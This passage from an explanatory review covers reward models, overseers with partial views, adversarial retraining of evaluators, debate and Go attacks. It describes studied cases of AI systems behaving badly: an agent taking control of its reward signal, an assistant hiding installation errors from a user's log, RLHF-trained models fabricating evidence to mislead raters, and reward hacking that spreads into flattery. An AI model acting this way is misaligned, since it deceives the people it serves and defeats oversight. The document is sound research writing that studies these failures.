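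Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described a similar ambiguity for agents in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with reward being the number on the box and with reward being whatever number the camera sees. The agent could test this by holding up paper with a high number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, and the agent would learn that reward is what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would go on to take control of its reward in this way. An overseer's labels have the same ambiguity, because past labels are consistent both with reward for good outputs and with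 reward for outputs that get the label "good".

### Overseers who see only part of what happens

An overseer doesn't need to be careless or biased to give misleading labels. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed an overseer who sees only part of the agent's behaviour. If s is everything that happened, o is what the person sees and G(s) is the true value, the person judges o by its expected value:

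judged value of o = the sum, over all s, of B(s | o) × G(s).

Here B(s | o) is the probability the person assigns to s after seeing o. A learner that assumes people see everything treats this judged value as the true one.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A user who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the user values an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

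| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this user's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, it would report errors only if the user believed that a silent log had a more than 83% chance of hiding a failure.

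Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that people overestimate the agent more than before and the agent scores better as a result. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent corrects an underestimate in a way that does more harm than good. For example, if silence normally means success but the user suspects that the assistant did nothing, the assistant will print long logs that the user would prefer not to read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next week's.

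Lang and colleagues proved that if, in their setting, what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no chance involved, and feedback is unlimited, training can go wrong in only two ways. When it favours a behaviour that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive, or the person's beliefs about what happened to be reasonable. It does assume that, given those beliefs, the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Real people's choices don't, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

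### Correcting for what the overseer believed

When a log doesn't show what happened, a user who approves of it is approving of what they think happened. If developers knew what the user imagined, they could attribute the approval to that event instead of the real one, and so learn more from the same labels about what the user wants.

Lang and colleagues showed that even if the developers know B exactly, they can't distinguish two value functions that have the same average under every belief the person might hold. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the hiding command. The developers can therefore learn only the average value of those two outcomes from feedback, and a function that gives enormous value to success with the command still fits. In the example with long logs, however, the feedback determines the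 true values up to a constant.

They tested the correction on a simulated user in four versions of these two examples. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four, while training that accounted for the user's beliefs produced the right one in three. In one of those three, their theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with.

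Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes them using a few features that people care about. In one example, a person reviews pieces of code for four features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. The score is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how much of it the person thinks is present.

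If the reviewer never notices a security hole, a value function that rewards holes fits the scores just as well as one that punishes them. But suppose the reviewer gives 2 points to a piece of code that seems valid, and −3 to another that seems valid but has an obvious hole. From this one noticed hole, the developers can infer that a hole is worth −5 points. If they know that the reviewer overlooked a hole in the first piece, they can correct its score from 2 to −3.

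In general, the true values can be worked out from the feedback if the person perceives enough different combinations of features that every combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of them. The person can be wrong about many outputs as long as they react to each relevant feature somewhere in the data.

It is hard to know what people failed to notice. In the code example, someone or something has to detect the hidden hole, and a developer who could do that reliably could have labelled the code correctly in the first place. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large language models, which may already represent both what a piece of code does and what a reader would think it does. The idea is reasonable, but they did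 not test it. It also depends on an assumption about which of people's reactions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this assumption cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

### How training on approval affects human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether people become worse at judging an agent after it has trained for approval. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train an agent against a reward model.) In one task, the agent chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained one agent against a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons.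 The programming agent earned its reward by passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of the evaluators knew whether an output was produced before or after training. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved.

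| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent as long on the trained agents' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, but afterwards they were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs used to fail the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed every test the raters tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the agents became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

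Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reran part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the reward models had scored answers without seeing the story, so they could not check whether the answers were correct. The agent's copy of the story had been cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable from it, so the agent could not learn to answer correctly. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained agent almost always chose the same letter, A or B, whatever the question.

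Chandna and colleagues then gave a newer language model and the general reward model the whole story, and let the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In a control run with the newer model but the story cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole story accounts for most of the gain. In the original run, the reward model's score had risen while accuracy fell. This did not happen again, even in the control run, so they could not fully identify its cause. They reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short.

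In a discussion of the re-analysis, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the information deliberately, because real overseers often have no time to check a long source. The human results are still valid measurements of those particular agents, and they show that an agent can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when the evaluator has no access to the facts. They are much weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary training, where the evaluator can see at least some of the facts and the agent can often gain more by being right.

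### Learners that do better than their labels

A learner doesn't have to copy its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could do. Their measure, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses, is

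share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment with photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained student, or 41.5%. The student had learned useful visual features before it saw any labels, and the labels mostly showed it which of these to use.

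On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict a label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The result was much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most here. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A reward model trained on a weak overseer's labels was therefore only slightly better than the overseer.

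How much a student recovers depends heavily on the type of error in its labels. In a simplified test, Burns and colleagues built a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, and the student was hardly better than the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In the main experiments, large students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than small students did, but Burns and colleagues expect very capable models to be good at predicting human errors because they learn from so much human text. Their students also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, which doesn't exist for tasks beyond human ability.

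More training can remove the student's advantage over its supervisor. On chatbot preferences, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had finished its first pass through the data. With unlimited labels, a student that simply fits them would copy the supervisor perfectly and be no more accurate. An oversight league retrains its evaluator on a growing collection of labels, so any advantage the evaluator has over its overseer may shrink as training continues.

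Later theory is consistent with this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error, finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Those assumptions matter a great deal, because disagreement can also mean that the student has got worse.

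The evidence on larger gaps between supervisor and student is mixed. Bigger students recovered a larger share in the language tasks but a smaller one in chess puzzles. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, on photographs, the share fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student. Even a very capable evaluator therefore may not avoid adopting its overseer's mistakes.

### Strengthening the overseer

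Most researchers who acknowledge these problems propose improving the overseer. An AI assistant can point out flaws in an output, write tests for a program, or divide a large judgement into parts small enough for a person to check. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge can reach the right answer on a question too difficult to settle alone.

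Debate experiments have used the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue in front of judges who couldn't read the story. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for instance by having them generate several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive agents made the raters less accurate in Wen and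 colleagues' experiment.

The presence of an opponent is one likely reason for the difference. Another is that Khan and colleagues let the debaters quote from the story and showed the judge that the quotations were genuine, so there was always some checkable evidence. The judges in both debate experiments could also have answered the questions themselves if they'd had the text. An overseer who couldn't understand the text would be in a worse position.

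*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) rated language models on the Elo scale used in chess and had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. At a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time when it had to find a flaw deliberately planted in code. Success rates fell further as the gap widened. The result therefore depends on the task as much as on the method.

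Assisting the overseer changes where the process ends. In the eight-answer example, a critic that checks sources would let the overseer reject polished errors, and the intended evaluator would fit the labels again once the developers had also relabelled the old outputs. Otherwise, the overseer's earlier mistakes would stay in the data and continue to rule that evaluator out. But the process would still lead at best to the overseer's judgements. The critic may also have blind spots, and may well share the agent's if both come from the same language model.

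Supporters of assistance can answer that the overseer only has to be right about outputs the agent can produce. If the assistants improve along with the agent, the overseer might stay ahead of it indefinitely, and the end point would then match informed human judgement on all of those outputs. (Whether informed judgement has a single answer is a separate question.) Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They considered debate and several related schemes, and concluded that none would solve the problem of the diamond even if each overcame its other difficulties. The disagreement is about whether a model can use knowledge that no assistant with similar computing power could explain to a person. If it can, a debater who knows that the diamond is a fake may have no evidence that the judge could understand.

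## What repeated attack and retraining achieved in experiments

A full round in these experiments consists of attacking the current evaluator, labeling the outputs the attack finds, retraining the evaluator, and attacking it again. Rerunning the old attack shows only whether the evaluator has learned from the new labels, whereas a newly trained attacker can search for other errors. If the new attacker finds nothing, it may have missed the remaining false acceptances, and not every experiment includes a separate measure of accuracy that would reveal them.

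### Attacks guided by a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran such rounds on reward models for chatbots. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a special agent whose only task is to find answers that a reward model overrates. To recognise such answers without asking people, it uses a second reward model. The attacker's reward for an answer y to a question x is

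R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

Here R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second reward model, and T(x) is the average R₁ score of an ordinary chatbot's answers to the question. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight λ. An answer that scores below T(x) always gives the attacker a lower reward than one that scores above it.

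Suppose λ is 10 and T(x) is 0. An answer that the target scores at 1.5 and the second model at −2 earns the attacker 1.5 + 20 = 21.5. An answer that both models score at 1.5 earns 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. The large weight steers the attacker towards answers that the second model scores very low, and away from answers that both models score high but the target scores higher. In a simulated test, giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

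Bukharin and colleagues kept only the attacker's answers on which the two models disagreed far more than they do on ordinary answers. They paired each one with an ordinary answer of above-average score and labelled the attacker's answer as worse, without anyone reading either. A test with a gold evaluator gives this rule some support. Among the attacker's answers, more disagreement went with lower quality (a correlation of −0.70), but among ordinary answers there was almost no relationship (−0.05). Disagreement is therefore a fair sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme.

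They attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer and a judge preferred the alternative.

| Reward model under attack | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

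People judged that agents that simply trained for too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. The human figures come from four people and about 50 samples per method, so the two lower figures are uncertain by about 5 percentage points. Each reward model had a different weakness, and attacks on one mostly failed against the others. The judges also disagreed a lot about the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the attacks may fool AI judges too.

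The same figures roughly indicate how good the automatic labels are. In about a fifth of cases for the two larger models, people did not agree that the attacker's answer was worse, though some of these cases were ties.

Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, rather than these three. They added around 1,000 attack pairs to the original comparisons and started from scratch each time. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Agents trained against the hardened reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as agents trained in the usual way. In the simulated version, the best quality an agent reached was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that quality didn't collapse afterwards.

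The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the hardened model scored 83.99 and the conventional one 83.29. The hardened model did better on difficult chat comparisons (64.0 against 61.2) and on reasoning, but slightly worse on easy chat comparisons and on safety. RewardBench was not a fully independent test, because the researchers had used it to choose which version of each model to keep. Resistance to attack could improve greatly without a similar gain in accuracy because the attacks used answers unlike those in the tests, so measuring resistance is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

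Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting agents worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted because the attacker's answers were too alike. This weakens Bricman's argument that an agent can supply unlimited examples of what people don't want, since a large supply of similar examples may do harm. The method also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on one type of graphics processor.

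The most important limitation, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attack can miss a bad answer if all the reward models rate it highly. In the example above, the formula gives the attacker −13.5 for a polished but incorrect answer that both models score at 1.5, so training steers the attacker away from errors that the two models share. Such errors are common. For instance, the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all came to favour lists. The attack stops working when it runs out of answers that the target accepts and the second model strongly rejects.

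The automatic label also always matches the second model's judgment, so if that model wrongly rejects an answer, the target learns to reject it too. Repeated rounds therefore push the target towards accepting only what both models accept. This removes false acceptances but may add false rejections that the attack cannot find.

### Iterated training with a gold evaluator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a version of the cycle that AI companies commonly use, in which the agent in training is the attacker and people compare its latest answers before each new round. Here, a gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters replaced the people, so every label was right by definition.

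In each of four rounds, the agent wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold evaluator chose the better answer in each pair. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these choices. An agent with 410 million parameters then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues repeated almost every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the agent's true quality, as measured by the gold evaluator, rose and then fell below zero as its behaviour moved far from where it had started. By the fourth round, agents that restarted from their original state each round stayed above zero over the same range of change in behaviour. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold evaluator's narrowed with each round, but most of the gains came in the first three. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every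 setting.

Reward models trained on all the labels did best, which supports the oversight league's practice of keeping old examples. But by the fourth round they had four times as many labels, and more labels help whatever their source. In a fairer comparison, reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round models, so the agent's newer outputs were more informative than its early ones. This is some of the best evidence that agent pressure moves an evaluator towards the intended one, at least when the labels are right.

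However, the evaluator improved mostly on behaviour similar to what had been labelled most recently. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spread of scores from the two evaluators on new instructions, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two sets of scores grew more alike as the agent's behaviour approached the kind most recently labelled, then grew apart as the agent moved beyond it. A further round improves the evaluator on behaviour the agent has already shown, but more training then changes that behaviour.

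Agents that continued from their previous state did worse than agents that started afresh. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had made their answers less varied. An oversight league never restarts its agent, so it could have the same problem, and an agent whose answers vary little would also supply few new kinds of counterexample.

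These models are very small by current standards, and four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining overoptimisation would eventually disappear.

### Prover-verifier games

Mathematics problems with known answers provide correct labels without a gold evaluator. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school-level problems to train an evaluator, called a verifier, against a single language model, called a prover. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, half of them correct, and then trains a new prover against it.

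Kirchner and colleagues aim for a sound verifier, which rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could produce. They also want the verifier and the helpful prover to be complete as a pair, meaning that the prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts its solution. They proved that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the provers respond as well as possible. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. In this ideal game, a verifier that defeats every attacker therefore rejects every incorrect solution. It may still reject a correct solution written in another way, because completeness covers only the helpful prover's solutions.

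Real training offers no such guarantee, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how hard verifiers from successive rounds were to fool. They trained new sneaky provers against each one, using three reward schemes. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against later verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Two of the three attacks still fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round.

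Two of the attacks counted as successful only if at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attack could therefore cause the verifier to accept some wrong solutions and still count as a failure. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

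They also tested accuracy directly by giving each verifier a set of solutions to one problem, half correct and half incorrect, and checking whether the one it ranked highest was correct. Verifiers from later rounds ranked a correct solution first more often, even in large sets. In this experiment, verifiers that were more resistant to attack were also more accurate, as one would hope when every label is right.

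Two variations worked less well, although their labels were just as reliable. One scored solutions first on whether they were right or wrong, as the role required, and only then on persuasiveness. Later verifiers in that variation were not consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell their solutions apart by style without learning to check the mathematics. This would be a case of underdetermination in which the agent's own outputs created the misleading clue.

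The other variation rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, as in ordinary training against a reward model. Overoptimisation generally set in later with each round. But the training did not reliably protect the verifiers from other kinds of attack. When the researchers tried these, resistance had increased in some cases but not in others.

In later rounds, people given 45 seconds per solution found the helpful prover's work easier to judge and the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot, though the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If people had supplied the labels, they might have missed these subtler errors and labelled the solutions as good examples. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on known answers and will be less useful where these are too difficult or expensive to collect.

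### Labels from the evaluator itself

Correct labels are expensive for most tasks, so several newer methods try to do without them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to guide the search for its own errors. To find false rejections, they start with a language model trained to give good answers. At each word, they choose one of the language model's most likely continuations that lowers the reward model's score. This should produce a good answer that the reward model scores low. To find false acceptances, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences and choose continuations that raise the score.

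This search addresses a gap in the oversight league, whose agent has no incentive to reveal false rejections. But its labels assume that the well-trained language model gives good answers and the reversed one gives bad answers. Pathmanathan and Huang had two other language models check the labels, but used the answers without human review. They suggest that developers could add human labels to make the method more reliable.

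The researchers applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, since earlier work suggested that these have the most influence. They then retrained the model with corrected versions of the pairs it got wrong. On average, it became more resistant to four kinds of superficial change, such as added length, and stayed about as accurate on unaltered answers. They made only one pass, so the experiment does not show whether further passes would eventually have found no more errors. The four changes are also fairly simple and known in advance, which makes them a much easier test than a new attacker.

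In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model also supplies the labels. During the agent's training, it scores a group of answers to each question and estimates the average score. It labels answers clearly above the average as good and those clearly below it as bad. The reward model then learns to push the two groups' scores further apart, and the agent trains on the new scores. Average accuracy on six sets of tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A chatbot trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, up from 51.7%, and 33.9% on another, up from 30.2%.

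The gains are real but small, and this method cannot correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. Suppose the average score is 2, a flattering wrong answer scores 3 and a plain correct one scores 1. The method treats the wrong answer as a good example and the correct answer as a bad one, so retraining makes the error worse. The method probably helps because most of the initial rankings are right and training extends them to borderline cases. Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a reward-seeking agent produces difficult examples for the reward model, but those examples still need the right labels.

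Other methods take their labels from outside the evaluator. In *RLAnything* (2026), the reward model judges each step of a task and earns reward for agreeing with a signal based partly on the final outcome. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an evaluator learns from human-labelled examples before each update of the agent, so that it keeps up with the agent's changing outputs. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model turns correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones, and the reward model has to detect them. Outside labels limit how far the two models can drift together, but only on tasks that have such labels.

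Training the agent and its evaluator together does not by itself end the cycle of attack and retraining. *ARCO* (2026) updates both on the same outputs, and notes that every improvement in the agent exposes new errors in the evaluator. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the agent's internal states, which looked different when the agent was overoptimising. A discriminator trained alongside the agent on demonstrations reduced cheating on a programming task, though *Right in the Right Way* (2026) warns that it may not always do so.

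Some evidence suggests that corrections spread beyond the errors that prompted them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to detect the exploitation from the reward model's internal calculations. A detector trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits on others. Exploitation also spread. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more flattering, although nothing in its training rewarded flattery. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that agents trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their original behaviour and wrote answers that an AI judge preferred.

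*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that each reward model gave higher scores to a different quality that it could not check, and that agents learned to supply that quality. One reward model led its agent to invent details, and another led its agent to avoid the question. Flattery went undetected but earned no extra reward, and it persisted without growing. Such an error could survive many rounds of attack and then become a problem if a later version of the evaluator rewards it.

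The same experiments compared ways to use a limited budget for outside checks. At the same average penalty, frequent checks with mild penalties improved the agents' answers, while rare checks with severe penalties made almost no difference. Combining reward models from different families produced worse answers than using no checks.

### Go as a test with an objective score

In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so mistaken labels and ambiguous preferences are not a concern. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that evaluates positions by estimating each player's chance of winning. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays.

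In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their early attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After they added a simple rule to KataGo that blocked the attacker's trick, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A newly trained attacker found an unrelated weakness and won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. This attacker still lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to misjudge whether a certain type of large group of stones was safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the group.

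KataGo's developers began adding positions from this attack to the program's training in December 2022. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits using a slightly different form of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and also ran nine rounds of attack and defence of their own. In each round, they trained the program to beat the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker to beat the program. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the defended programs. The result for December 2023 at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the work.

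| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

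With a modest amount of search, the final program beat all the earlier attackers in the series almost every time. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program, yet it succeeded at 512 visits, so nine rounds had not removed the weakness. The defence did help, because this attacker failed at 4,096 visits, a level at which the original attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

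Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same trick. Human players see only minor differences between the variations and find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had seen many correctly labelled examples but hadn't learned the general rule, so each correction covered too few of the variations. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a different type of neural network to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 visits.

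This shared weakness is a problem for methods that look for disagreement. Without further training, Wang, Gleave and colleagues' attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs, and a Go expert on the team learned its strategy and beat several programs without computer help. Programs from separate developers all made an error that amateurs avoid. An attack in the style of Adv-RM that used one of these programs as its second evaluator could easily have missed that error.

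The attacker trained in the last of the nine rounds beat every program in the series, even when the programs searched heavily. The defence had seemed to be working in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, when the attackers did relatively poorly against the programs they were meant to beat. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs from those rounds were no more robust than the final one, and that the attackers had probably got stuck during training. Bukharin and colleagues ended their training when the attack stopped working. The same rule might have ended the Go experiment too early.

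Larger efforts might still do better. Defending against a fixed attacker took little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, which would require faster ways to find them.

A later experiment outside games followed the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. An attacker initially fooled it 91.2% of the time. After retraining, that attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%, while the network's ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker then found a different weak point. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning systems, reports that defences in that field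 similarly addressed particular attacks but usually failed against other kinds.

### From a failed attack to an accurate evaluator

An attacker can fail even when the evaluator has a serious weakness, so its failure is only limited evidence that the evaluator is right. The more often attackers miss such weaknesses, the weaker that evidence is. In the Go series, three of nine attackers did poorly against programs that another attacker later beat, which gives a rough estimate of how often this happens for one method.

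Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their retrained evaluator has a serious weakness, and that an attack would find it two times out of three. If the attack fails, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5) = 25%.

Three failed attacks in a row would lower the chance that a weakness remains to about 4%, but only if the attacks were independent. Attackers with the same starting point and the same reward tend to miss the same weaknesses. If the attack cannot find a weakness at all, such as an error that Adv-RM's two reward models share, the chance stays at 50% however often the developers repeat the attack.

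Developers could estimate the miss rate by planting a known weakness in an evaluator and checking whether the attack finds it. They could also vary the attackers' starting points and rewards, as Kirchner et al. and Tseng et al. did to some extent. But even an attack that found every false acceptance would not measure false rejections.

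## Which of the fitting evaluators training tends to pick

Even a long series of attacks and corrections can leave several evaluators that fit the labels but disagree on new cases. Which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning everything apart from the labels that makes one evaluator more likely than another. This bias comes from the network's design, the training procedure and, for a reward model, the language model it starts from.

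Labels can't shift the balance between two evaluators that both fit them. Imagine an idealised learner that picks at random among the fitting evaluators, in proportion to some starting weight. For any evaluators A and B,

odds of A over B after the labels = odds before × (probability of the labels under A / probability of the labels under B).

If both evaluators fit the labels, the labels have probability 1 under each, so the odds between the evaluators don't change. Suppose the learner starts out nine times as likely to pick "accept if sourced" as "accept if correct". After a million labels that fit both, the odds are still nine to one. A single incorrect, sourced answer labelled bad would rule out "accept if sourced" and cut the odds to zero. Adam's objection therefore matters much less if the learner starts out favouring the intended evaluator.

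### The pull of simple shortcuts

Neural networks tend to rely on whichever useful feature is easiest to learn. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin tube in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the tube, and then it does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

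Lee and colleagues also ran a controlled test with pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the training data, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. The researchers then broke the pairing and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the photograph. Classifiers trained in the usual way were right no more than 50% of the time, as one would expect if they had learned to read the digit and ignore the photograph.

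An evaluator of hospital letters can score them on many simple features, such as length, layout and a warm tone. Whether the dose is right is harder to learn, so training may pick an evaluator that relies on the simple features and ignores the dose.

### A concept the learner may already have

The best argument that the bias favours the intended evaluator is that pretraining changes what is easy to learn. To predict vast amounts of human text well, a language model needs some representation of what people want. A reward model built on that language model therefore needs the labels only to identify the concept, not to learn it from scratch. Bricman's point about the implicit knowledge in language models is a modest version of this argument.

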